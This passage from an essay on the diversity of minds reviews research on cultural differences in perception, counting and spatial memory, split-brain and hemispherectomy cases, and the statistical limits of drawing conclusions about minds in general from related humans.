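These results are harder to dismiss than the Coffer result, because a drawing of parallel lines has a correct answer. But they are still reports of what people saw, collected in different languages from people with very different experience of tests and printed patterns. Differences in how the researchers ran the sessions could also add to the gap, as they probably did in Segall's study.

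Attention could also explain some of the differences, since two people may process an image in the same way but notice different parts of it. Amir and Firestone think this may apply to cultural differences in how people interpret ambiguous pictures. In *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, Amir told Scientific American that upbringing may guide people's attention and memory, and so affect what they report seeing. Attention is a good explanation of the Coffer result. It could also explain the café wall result if villagers concentrate on the lines and ignore the tiles, but nobody has shown that they do.

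Earlier studies of the Himba used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. The Himba saw a weaker illusion than English participants, and Himba who had visited a town even once saw a stronger one than those who had not. A single visit may have quickly changed how they saw the circles, but the studies can't establish this because the visitors had chosen to go, sometimes because of their health. People who had visited many times were also no more susceptible than people who had gone once. Testing whether visits strengthen the illusion would require sending people to town at random.

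Kroupin and colleagues conclude that the question of which parts of vision are universal is wide open. That seems fair for the café wall illusion. But for the Müller-Lyer illusion, the evidence from animals and blind people would still hold even if someone found that the illusion's strength varied greatly between cultures.

### Counting without number words

Differences in how people handle exact quantities are larger and better established. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, the psychologist Michael Frank and colleagues asked Pirahã speakers to describe sets of objects as the researchers removed them one at a time. Some speakers used the word that linguists had translated as "one" for as many as six objects.

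Frank's team then laid out between four and ten spools of thread and asked 14 people to put down the same number of balloons. They did this almost perfectly when they could place each balloon opposite a spool. They made many more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first, or dropped them one by one into a can. Their errors grew with the number of objects, as happens when people estimate.

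An earlier study by Peter Gordon, from 2004, had found mistakes even in the simple matching task. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora got the same result as Gordon in 2012. They suggested that Frank's team got a different result because Madora had previously tried to teach invented number words in the village where the team worked. If they are right, a modest amount of teaching had a noticeable effect.

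The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words only up to about five and use most of them loosely. Pierre Pica and colleagues tested 55 Mundurukú and 10 French people in 2004. The Mundurukú were about as good as the French at judging which of two clouds of up to 80 dots had more, but they were less accurate at exact subtraction. In that task, participants watched dots go into a can and some come out, then had to say how many were left. The answer was never more than two, but the Mundurukú did worse as the starting number rose towards eight, while the French were nearly always right.

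So people without number words can estimate quantities like everyone else, but they lack a way to keep track of exactly seven things. English speakers have the same limitation when they can't use their number words. In 2012, Frank and colleagues gave English speakers the tasks used with the Pirahã while having them repeat speech aloud, which stopped them from counting in their heads. Like the Pirahã, they matched visible rows correctly but relied on estimates in the harder tasks.

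A comparison within one society supports the same conclusion. Some Tsimane' adults in Bolivia can count higher than others. Benjamin Pitt and colleagues tested 30 of them in 2022 and found that they matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. Studying a single society removes most of the differences in language and way of life that complicate comparisons between the Amazon and Boston, but it leaves open whether people who deal with exact quantities more often also learn more number words.

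Counting therefore looks like a learned tool of the kind Heyes describes, one that uses mental abilities everybody has. It can be slow to learn. The linguist Daniel Everett and his wife taught evening classes to Pirahã adults for eight months in 1980, and reported that nobody learned to count to ten. The adults had grown up without any use for counting, whereas a Boston student spent years of childhood learning most of what they know about numbers.

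The Pirahã also show that a mind can speak, plan a hunt and raise children without knowing the difference between seven and eight objects in a can. A study of students alone might suggest that any mind able to do the first three things would also know that difference.

### Left and right, or uphill and downhill

English speakers say a cup is left of a plate. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, say it is uphill or downhill of the plate, even on a level table. In the 1990s, Stephen Levinson, Penelope Brown and colleagues tested whether this difference affects how people remember where things are.

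Researchers showed people a row of toy animals on a table, then had them turn around and set out the animals in the same way on another table. Suppose a person first faces north, with a cow on the left, at the western end of the row, and a pig on the right. After turning to face south, someone who keeps the cow on the left puts it at the eastern end, while someone who keeps it at the western end puts it on the right. Most Dutch participants preserved the left-right order, and most Tzeltal speakers preserved the compass directions. Researchers found a similar match between language and memory in several other communities.

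Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman replied in 2002 that "the same way" is ambiguous, and that people may guess what the experimenter wants. The surroundings could also matter, since villagers usually took the test near familiar landmarks and students took it in bare rooms. Li and Gleitman found that American students also kept the animals in line with the surroundings when they had a conspicuous landmark. Levinson's group answered that Dutch students still used left and right outdoors, and that the landmark test had not properly separated the possible strategies.

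In 2011, Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave the Tzeltal speakers problems that had only one right answer. Some required people to keep track of positions relative to their own bodies, which the Tzeltal language does not encourage. The participants solved these easily, and generally did better on them than on problems that required fixed directions. So they had the idea of left and right, even if they did not usually describe a table that way.

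Daniel Haun, Levinson and colleagues found a more lasting difference in the same year, between Dutch schoolchildren and children who speak Hai||om in Namibia. At least at that age, the children could not easily switch to the other group's strategy when told to, and they made more mistakes when they tried. Practice can also produce skill. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language that uses compass directions for nearly everything, could point to distant places out of sight with an average error of about 14 degrees.

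Everybody can evidently use both methods, but communities differ in which one they practise. Haun's group earlier found that chimpanzees, other great apes and German four-year-olds tend to remember hiding places by the surroundings rather than by their own left and right. European children apparently start with this tendency and lose it. If so, culture can reverse a preference that humans inherited from the ancestors they share with other apes.

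### Wholes and parts

The psychologist Richard Nisbett proposed a broader difference between "analytic" Westerners, who concentrate on individual objects, and "holistic" East Asians, who pay more attention to context and relationships. In one experiment he ran with Takahiko Masuda, people watched for changes in pictures, such as one of a truck on a city street. Japanese participants noticed changes in the background faster than Americans did.

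Larger studies have given this idea mixed support. For *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, Frank and colleagues ran online versions of twelve tests that had previously shown a cultural difference. Amir and Firestone report that most of the differences did not appear and two were reversed. Chinese and American participants did not differ strongly on the Ebbinghaus illusion. But when they described a picture from memory, Chinese participants said more about the background and Americans more about the objects in front. Frank told Scientific American that the differences that did appear were mostly in tasks involving verbal descriptions or slow, deliberate reasoning.

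Children from different cultures also show some differences. *Cognitive diversity in context* reports a test of 240 American and Chinese children aged 3 to 12 that replicated three of four earlier findings.

A single divide between East and West looks less plausible when researchers include more countries. *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast 993 university students could pick out the whole or the parts of figures such as a large shape made up of small ones. The countries differed, but not in the way that Nisbett's theory predicts. A summary by the same researchers, *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (University of the Philippines, 2026), notes that Filipino and Slovak students had very similar results. University students are probably more alike across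 countries than other people are, so the study could have missed differences in the wider population.

Questionnaires have not settled whether East Asians think more holistically than Westerners, as Nisbett proposed. In *Friendships are more group‐oriented in the United Kingdom than in Japan*, Japanese participants scored as less holistic than British ones, the reverse of the prediction, though the researchers caution that the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in both countries. But Setionago (2026), in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, describes a study in which East Asians were the most willing to accept contradictions, which is one part of what Nisbett meant by holistic thinking.

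The results may reflect several separate habits, some of which differ between East Asia and the West. None of them suggests that either group can't do what the other does. An American who describes the red bicycle and leaves out the lawn can describe the lawn when asked. If the habits are this easy to change, they add little to the known range of human minds.

### Tests that children learn at school

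The tests can be part of the problem. Executive function is psychologists' term for the abilities people need to control their thinking, such as ignoring distractions and switching between rules. In a common test of these abilities, a child sorts cards by colour and then switches to sorting them by shape.

Kroupin and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, compared children from industrialized societies with universal schooling and children from rural communities without schools. The two groups differed profoundly on typical tests of executive function, sometimes in how they approached a task as well as how well they did it. Kroupin and colleagues conclude that the tests measure culturally specific skills as well as universal abilities.

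This doesn't mean that unschooled children have poor self-control. A child who does badly at the card game may herd goats all day without losing any. At school, children practise tasks like sorting cards on a stranger's instructions for no practical purpose. Two sets of critics responded to the study, and in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) defended an account of executive function that does not start from any special setting, such as a classroom.

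Researchers could test this by teaching unschooled children the card game for a week. If the children caught up, the original gap would mostly be due to unfamiliarity with the game. If only years of school closed the gap, schooling would be changing something more general about how children control their attention. That would mean a large part of what psychologists have measured as normal human development depends on schooling, which most humans who ever lived never had.

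## How much of a brain can be divided or missing while a mind remains?

Growing up in a different culture doesn't change the overall layout of the brain, but surgery, illness and accidents of development can. In some people, surgeons have cut the two halves of the brain apart. Others have only one half, or lack a part that normally contains most of the brain's neurons. Two Canadian sisters have brains that are joined. These are the largest known differences in human brain anatomy, so they are an obvious place to look for unusual minds. Unlike comparisons between cultures, they also raise the question of whether one brain always means one mind.

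### Cutting the halves apart

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that links the brain's left and right hemispheres. Epileptic seizures can spread through it, so since the 1940s surgeons have sometimes cut it in patients whom drugs did not help, though the operation is now rare. In some of these "split-brain" patients, they also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres.

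The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes patients who at first seemed hardly changed after surgery. They talked and moved as before, had the same IQ and felt like themselves, which puzzled their surgeons.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry at Caltech and Michael Gazzaniga, then a graduate student, tested patients who had had the operation. They asked each patient to look at a central point, then briefly flashed a picture to one side of it. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of that point and mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak. Patients could name a picture on the right. When the picture was on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with their left hand.

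The same thing happens with touch. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller explains that a patient with a comb in the left hand can't say what it is, but will run it through their hair if told to use it.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides of the debate, describe a patient known as Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. He had no idea why he had drawn it. In another experiment, researchers flashed a digit on Joe's left. He guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he said the right one. This looks like two people playing a guessing game, but de Haan and colleagues point out that it could also be one person who knows the answer and has trouble getting the word out.

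### The case against two minds

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The patients could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view, and they did this equally well in speech or with either hand. This contradicts what textbooks taught for decades, that a split-brain patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand. The result also held when the patients were confident of their answers, which the team took as a sign of conscious perception. As expected, the patients couldn't tell whether a picture on the left matched one on the right. The team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

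Performance depended on the side on which a picture appeared. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and much better at putting names to pictures on the right, however the patient answered. If a separate mind controlled each hand, performance should also have depended on which hand the patient used.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied in *Unifying control over the body* that two separate systems could produce the same results. Surgeons leave the lower parts of the brain connected, and these could carry rough information about location from one side to the other. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, perhaps enough for pointing, so the hemisphere that saw the flash may have moved the hand on that side. The hemispheres may also cue each other, for instance through eye or face movements too small for an observer to notice.

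There is good evidence that cueing happens. A patient called LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that researchers flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted to silently counting up until one number "stood out". Pinto's team objected that cueing should take time, and that their patient pointed equally fast with either hand. But Volz and colleagues note that Pinto's team did not publish response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would have been most informative.

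Drawings can also suggest more unity than there is. When a patient called JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. When he saw "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew the food. The simplest explanation is that the hemispheres took turns using the same hand, each drawing the word it had seen.

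Volz and colleagues also have some direct evidence for separate streams of visual consciousness. Split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when researchers spread the display over both sides of the visual field instead of showing it all on one. People with intact brains were no faster. So each half of a divided brain can run its own search, though that doesn't make it a separate mind. When healthy people track several moving objects, each hemisphere follows the ones on the opposite side, and nobody concludes that these people have two minds.

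The debate has continued. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) argued in *Visual integration across fixation* that the operation splits automatic processes but not conscious ones.

### The last centimetre

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much connection the hemispheres need. The researchers tested three people with a fully cut corpus callosum and one man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested.

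The researchers compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that needed both. The table gives the number of correct answers, with the score for the one-hemisphere version first in each pair.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Counting fingers aloud: shown on right, on left | Locating a touch: with same hand, with other hand | Naming an object: in right hand, in left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
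| BT | about 1 cm left | 4/4, 4/4 | 10/10, 10/10 | 5/5, 4/5 |
| NR | fully cut | 4/5, 2/5 | 7/8, 3/8 | 5/5, 3/5 |
| TJ | fully cut | 3/3, 0/3 | 26/26, 4/30 | 6/6, 0/1 |
| LJ | fully cut | not tested | 3/4, 0/3 | 4/5, 1/5 |

TJ said that she felt nothing in her left hand, so the researchers stopped the naming test after one object. But she showed without error where they had touched that hand, as long as she answered with the same hand.

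Bekir and colleagues interpret these results as support for the classical picture and evidence against Pinto's account. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is hard to reconcile with the idea that one perceiver has full use of both hands. Other scores are less clear. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which the researchers count as chance because someone guessing among five options would do that well about 6% of the time. But if NR didn't know which five objects to expect, he would have been much less likely to get three right by guessing. In the visual task, patients had to say how many fingers they saw, so it didn't test Pinto's claim that patients can say where something appeared.

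BT's results were more surprising because anatomists associate the back of the corpus callosum with vision. The researchers expected him to fail at touch, but he did well at everything. In a 2025 companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues used brain scans to measure how closely activity in one hemisphere followed activity in the other. This coordination broke down in patients with a complete cut but remained widespread in those who had kept some fibres, including BT. Miller told Fernandez that signals from the front of BT's brain seem to take an unusual route to the back, where they may cross over.

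Time may also have helped. BT had lived with his cut for about six years before the tests, and the other three for between six months and three years. Earlier patients who had kept only the same part of the corpus callosum had trouble with touch in tests within months of surgery. But time alone doesn't seem to be enough. Pinto's two patients had their operations decades before he tested them, according to Discover magazine, and they still couldn't compare pictures across the two sides. The brain seems able to restore nearly all of its unity only if a small channel remains between its halves.

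### One mind, two, or no definite number

Oxford University Press (2017), summarising work by Pinto's team, describes the one-mind view, in which a single agent sees everything and controls the whole body but can't combine what comes from the left with what comes from the right. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of sync. Patients behave like one person and say they feel like one, which supports this view. Some have a hand that acts against their wishes, especially soon after surgery, but *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that they treat this as a misbehaving limb and don't report a second personality.

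Patients' reports are weak evidence, though, because they normally come from the hemisphere that can speak. We would hear the same reports if there were a second, silent mind. The left hand's actions are better evidence. De Haan and colleagues think a mute but conscious right hemisphere would probably have made itself known. Volz and colleagues think it has. The right hemisphere can match pictures to written words, remember them, and act on a judgement that the patient can't put into words. They find it hard to believe that this could happen without consciousness.

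Theories of consciousness also disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has. Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* identifies a conscious mind with a set of elements that share more information among themselves than any larger set containing them does. Cutting the corpus callosum leaves far more sharing within each hemisphere than between them, so on this theory one mind becomes two. The two hemispheres and the lower brain still form a whole, but a very weakly integrated one. Global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely from a central hub, also seems to imply two minds, since each hemisphere has its own hub. Recurrent processing theory is compatible with one mind, because it allows a mind to have experiences that it doesn't combine. We can't use these theories to settle the number, because researchers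 hope to use split-brain patients to decide between the theories.

Some philosophers reject the choice between one mind and two. In 1971, Thomas Nagel argued that no whole number of minds fits the evidence. Others say the patient has two overlapping minds. Suppose a patient sees a star on the left and a circle on the right while feeling anxious, and the anxiety reaches both hemispheres through the lower brain. The patient experiences the star together with the anxiety, and the anxiety together with the circle, but never the star together with the circle. In an ordinary mind, if two things are each experienced together with a third, they are also experienced together with each other. If that rule can fail, there may be no definite answer to how many minds the patient has.

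Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher who co-wrote the joint review, has argued that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. This would explain why patients' families don't notice a second person.

De Haan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the evidence was insufficient and proposed an experiment. A patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining the activity assigned to it, which a brain scan could detect separately in each hemisphere. Two minds choosing independently would agree about a quarter of the time, and agreement that low would be a serious problem for the one-mind view. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, because two minds with the same memories and tastes might often choose alike.

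### Living with one hemisphere

A person can have a mind with only one cerebral hemisphere. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect the other hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019, *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*) scanned six adults aged 20 to 31 who had had the operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. Four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left.

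Kliemann and colleagues looked for seven networks that previous work had found in healthy people. A network here is a set of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person lies still. In people with two hemispheres, most of these networks extend across both, so the researchers expected that a brain with only one might have profoundly rearranged them. They compared the patients with six matched volunteers and 1,482 other healthy people, and found all seven networks in the remaining hemisphere, with connections of normal strength inside each one. Connections between networks were stronger than in the healthy people, and in four of the six patients they were stronger than in 95% of the large comparison group.

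On tests where the population average is 100, the six averaged about 106 for verbal comprehension but only 85 for perceptual organization, which includes tasks like arranging blocks into patterns. Hemispherectomy also typically weakens one side of the body and causes blindness in half of the field of view. The researchers had deliberately chosen high-functioning patients, so the scores show what is possible after this operation rather than what is usual.

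A similar pattern can appear in people who lose a hemisphere as adults. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected most of a hemisphere because of a massive stroke. He had more cross-talk between all seven networks than 20 healthy people did. We can't tell from one patient how often adults recover this well, but his case suggests that the extra cross-talk doesn't depend on having the operation as a child.

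In most adults, the left hemisphere is more involved in recognising words and the right in recognising faces. Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested whether either hemisphere can do both, in about 40 people who had had one hemisphere removed or disconnected in childhood. The participants were right more than 80% of the time when judging whether two words or two faces differed, according to the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022). Pitt Med's *Overheard*, an interview with the researchers, reports that which hemisphere remained made no difference.

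The percentage of a brain that people have can't be compared with the percentage of answers they get right, though in the interview the researchers call it shocking that people with 50% of a brain score 80%. Someone who guesses whether two faces are the same will be right half the time, so a person who scores 80% may know the answer in only 60% of cases and guess in the rest. People with two hemispheres do better. The more impressive result is that either hemisphere can learn both skills, so the usual division of labour isn't fixed at birth.

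Smaller operations can also have lasting effects. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* describes patients who lost part of the visual system on one side in childhood. They had trouble recognising faces and objects but no particular trouble with words, perhaps because word recognition normally relies on one hemisphere, while face and object recognition use both.

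### The hemisphere that stays behind

Surgeons now often prefer a hemispherotomy, which leaves the diseased hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact but cuts its connections to the rest of the brain. The isolated hemisphere controls no muscles and receives nothing from the senses, except sometimes smell. Some researchers have wondered whether it could be an "island of awareness" that dreams without anyone knowing.

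Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before and after this kind of surgery. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large rear section of one hemisphere in the other three. In all ten, activity in the isolated part shifted from fast waves towards slow ones. Its balance of fast and slow activity then resembled that of 44 healthy children in fairly deep sleep, while the connected hemisphere still looked awake. The change persisted through the last recordings, made up to three years after surgery.

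The cause is probably the loss of signals from the lower brain. Split-brain patients keep these signals in both hemispheres, and *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that they don't sleep with one hemisphere at a time.

Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. Its activity wasn't quite like that of normal sleep, since it lacked spindles (short bursts of faster rhythm) and its slow waves were smaller and longer. People are also sometimes conscious during sleep. In one survey, they reported no experience in about 70% of awakenings from the deepest stage, but some experience in the rest. And people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can have strong slow waves while awake.

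Other brain scans don't settle whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients whose isolated hemispheres had less blood flow than normal but still had organised networks. Such networks can also persist under general anaesthesia, so their presence doesn't show that a hemisphere is conscious. If Colombo and colleagues are right, a living human hemisphere can keep most of its internal connections and still have no mind, so the number of living hemispheres is a poor guide to the number of minds.

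### A missing cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but contains about 80% of its neurons. In a 2015 paper, Feng Yu and colleagues in China described a 24-year-old woman who was born without one. She had gone to hospital because of dizziness and nausea. She had not walked unaided until she was seven. Her walk was still unsteady, her speech was slurred, and the doctors found a mild mental impairment. She was married and had a daughter.

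So a person can lack most of the usual neurons and still have a recognisably ordinary mind. The missing neurons are mostly tiny cells in a circuit that repeats throughout the cerebellum, and they mainly help make movement smooth and well timed. They also contribute to thought and emotion, which may explain why people born without a cerebellum often have difficulties beyond movement. Her case is good evidence against ranking minds by their number of neurons, but weaker evidence for a new kind of mind, since her brain mostly follows the usual design with one part missing.

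### Are people with severe hydrocephalus missing a brain?

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the brain and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", a 1980 article in *Science*, popularised the British paediatrician John Lorber's account of a student with the condition who had an IQ of 126 and a degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student's brain tissue was about a millimetre thick, compared with a normal thickness of about 4.5 centimetres.

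Critics at the time said that Lorber was being dramatic and that such scans are hard to interpret. Scanners of that period could not precisely measure a thin layer of tissue against bone, and Lorber does not seem to have published a full analysis of the student's scans. The tissue in hydrocephalus is also often squashed rather than missing. The cortex, the outer layer that contains the cell bodies, is only a few millimetres thick even in a healthy brain, and most of the tissue beneath it consists of nerve fibres. Slowly rising pressure can stretch and damage those fibres while leaving much of the cortex in place.

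Scan images make the loss of brain tissue look worse than it is. Imagine the brain as a ball with a smaller ball of fluid in the middle, 80% as wide. A slice through the centre is 64% fluid (0.8<sup>2</sup>), but the whole ball is only 51% fluid (0.8<sup>3</sup>). Hydrocephalus in infancy can also enlarge the skull. If the ball were 10% wider than an ordinary brain in every direction, the remaining tissue would be about 65% of an ordinary brain's volume (0.49 × 1.1<sup>3</sup>), although the scan would seem to show a thin rim around a hole.

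A better documented case is a French civil servant whom Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* in 2007. He was 44, married with two children, and had come to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Feuillet estimated by eye that the man's brain volume was reduced by 50% to 75% or more, though news stories said that 90% of his brain was missing. It is remarkable that he managed a job and a family with such an abnormal brain, but it did affect him. His IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95% of people.

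### Two brains with a bridge

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay signals from most of the senses to the cortex.

The twins' family noticed early on that a pinprick to one girl could make the other cry. When the girls were two, their neurosurgeon covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light at the other, and electrodes picked up a strong response over the visual area of the twin whose eyes were covered. The same thing happened when they swapped roles. In a 2011 *New York Times Magazine* article, Susan Dominus described Krista drinking while Tatiana seemed to feel the drink going down. A later documentary reported that each twin can see some of what the other sees and move some of the other's limbs.

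The evidence is mostly informal, since family members and film-makers have seen much more of the twins than scientists have. Two girls who are always together could also learn to read very small cues from each other, much as LB's hemispheres may have done. The test with the light is harder to explain that way, but a response in the visual area doesn't prove that a twin saw anything.

If both twins feel the same pinprick, they might have one shared pain or two similar pains with the same cause. Nobody knows how to tell which. Either way, they don't seem to be one mind. They like different foods, they argue, and Dominus never heard either say "we".

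### Has anything new been added?

These cases widen the known range of minds most clearly in how unified a mind can be. A split-brain patient may have more than one mind, and the Hogan twins probably have direct access to each other's senses. Studying only ordinary adults would suggest that neither is possible. An account of possible minds should therefore treat unity as something that can vary. This also matters for AI systems, since people can copy and merge them.

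The cases do much less to widen the range of what minds are made of. Surgery or disease removes parts of a brain, and the brain then works with what remains. Kliemann's patients had the same seven networks as everybody else, and BT's brain seems to reroute its signals through fibres he was born with. If a brain had ten parts that a person could survive without, removing them in every combination would give 1,024 different brains, but none would have a new part. Most of these people also had a nearly complete human brain for at least part of their development. People who lost as much but recovered less rarely become famous cases.

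The bridge between the twins' brains, however, is an added connection that no other known person has. It may let them see through each other's eyes, which nobody else can do. Some people born without a corpus callosum also grow nerve tracts that other brains don't have, and these may help their hemispheres work together. Kliemann and colleagues argue that the extra cross-talk in their patients is a new form of organisation, not just an extreme case of normal variation.

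So human brains can vary by addition as well as by loss, since new wiring can let a mind do something new even if every part it connects is standard. But the bridge between the twins joins two human brains whose visual systems grew in the usual way, and as far as anyone can tell, it carries ordinary human sight, taste and touch. A bat's echolocation would be a larger addition, and no injury or accident of growth has ever given a person the machinery for it.

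## What can a sample of related minds tell us about unrelated ones?

Every brain in the last section, including the Hogan twins', grew from the design that all humans inherit. Because humans are all related, the roughly eight billion people alive may provide little more evidence about minds in general than a single case would, even though they are an enormous sample for questions about humans.

### One family, however large

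Suppose we can score some feature of a mind on a single scale, such as how much it can hold in memory at once. We can write any mind's score as

*x* = *m* + *a* + *e*

where *m* is the average over all minds, *a* is the offset of the mind's family (how far the family's own average is from *m*), and *e* is the individual's departure from the family average. A family is a group of minds with a common origin. It could be a lineage that evolved, or a series of AI systems that engineers built to one design. All humans have the same *a*, and they differ in *e*.

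Suppose the human average is 100 and people typically differ from it by 10 points (the standard deviation). This gives us the spread of *e*, an individual's difference from the family average, but not the spread of *a*, the offset shared by a whole family of minds. People could have exactly the same scores whether family offsets are typically about 1 point, so that every family has nearly the same average, or about 1,000 points, so that most families are nothing like ours. Testing more people wouldn't help, because each new person has a new *e* but the same *a*.

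This is a problem for both views. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* gives a biological reason for humans to have a small spread of *e*, but Yudkowsky asserts the large spread of *a* without estimating it. Someone who holds the familiar-range view can't infer a small spread of *a* from human data either.

We can put a number on what a sample from one family is worth. Its effective sample size is the number of unrelated minds that would estimate *m* equally well. Let *r* be the correlation between members of the same family, which is the share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from *a*. If we average *n* members of one family, the differences in *e* gradually cancel out but *a* stays. The effective sample size is then

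*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For eight billion people, this gives:

| *r* | Spread of families compared with spread within a family | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | families don't differ | 8 billion |
| 0.01 | about a tenth as large | 100 |
| 0.5 | equal | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 times as large | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | about 10 times as large | 1.01 |

If *r* is 0.9, a hundred people are already worth 1.1 independent cases, and the rest of humanity adds almost nothing.

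The value of 0.9 is an illustration. We can't calculate *r* from humans alone, because we would need to know the spread of *a*, and *r* could be high for one feature and low for another. Even 1.1 is generous, because it applies to estimating the average. To estimate how much families differ, we need at least two of them, and humans are only one.

The model also requires "the average over all minds" to be well defined. We could average over the AI systems that companies have built, because we could list them. To average over all possible minds, we would first have to decide how much weight to give each kind, and human data can't settle that.

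### Species that count once

In 1698, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens argued that the inhabitants of other planets are probably much like those of Earth. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) recounts that part of his evidence was that species in Europe and America are similar although they live far apart. Huygens wrote long before Darwin and didn't know that these species have common ancestors, so he didn't realize that he was using related species to draw a conclusion about unrelated ones.

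Biologists made a related mistake well into the twentieth century. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagined a researcher who measures eight species to test whether brain size increases with body size. If the species are four pairs of close relatives, they provide little more than four independent data points, and a standard test will give a significant result too often. Forty species in two groups of 20 close relatives provide closer to three independent points than to 40.

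Choosing species at random doesn't solve the problem. In another of Felsenstein's examples, two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical ones. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random is still effectively sampling two species without knowing it. Similarly, a survey that sampled every country fairly would correct the bias towards Western participants, but it would still measure only one family of minds.

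A sample of related species can contain much less information than its size suggests. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated how much related species reveal about their common ancestor. For flower size, 25 plant species gave as much information as 5.54 independent ones. In a family tree of 49 mammals, the figure was 6.11. Adding more species can't raise the number above a limit that depends on how many branches leave the root of the tree and how soon they split again. In both trees, 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as much information as the full set. The best choices come from branches that separated early. By the same logic, studying one octopus should teach a psychologist more about minds in general than studying another million people.

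Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that adapt almost instantly to present conditions. Ancestry stops mattering for these traits, so related species count as independent data points. Something similar could hold for minds. If every mind that faces a certain problem has to solve it in the same way, families of minds will hardly differ in that respect, and humans will be a good guide to the rest. But we would have to look at other families to find out whether this happens.

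### How minds get into the sample

Selection effects add to the problem of shared descent. A possible mind has to pass several filters before anyone can study it, and these favour some kinds of mind over others. A filter can narrow the observed range by removing some kinds altogether, or distort it by making some kinds look more common than they are.

Natural selection can only choose among the designs that mutation produces, and mutation produces some far more often than others. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, studied this in RNA, a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape. There are about a trillion chains of 20 letters, but they fold into only 11,218 shapes, and 5% of the shapes account for 58% of the chains. For chains of 55 letters, about four trillion shapes are possible, and 0.1% of them account for about 75% of the natural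 examples in a database. They predicted several properties of natural RNA remarkably well by generating chains at random, with no natural selection.

Evolution can even favor a common design over a better one. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes simulations in which a population settled on a frequent RNA shape although a fitter, rarer one was within reach. Common designs may also be alike. According to *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), simple models of how bodies develop suggest that the forms evolution can find are closely clustered and that the most frequent forms are the most similar to one another.

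If the same is true of brains, the minds that evolved are a small and lopsided selection of the minds that could work. This is very uncertain, because nobody has done the calculation for brains. Even a small share can contain a lot of variety, since 0.1% of the four trillion shapes in the RNA example is four billion.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place cells, animals, robots and AI systems on maps of different kinds of cognition. They find clusters with large empty regions between them, which they attribute to evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of engineering. On their map of systems without brains, they regard most of the gaps as designs that nobody has made yet, rather than impossible ones. Positions on that map are only relative, so the width of a gap means little. But a region on a map of known minds could be empty either because such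 minds are impossible or because none has been made yet.

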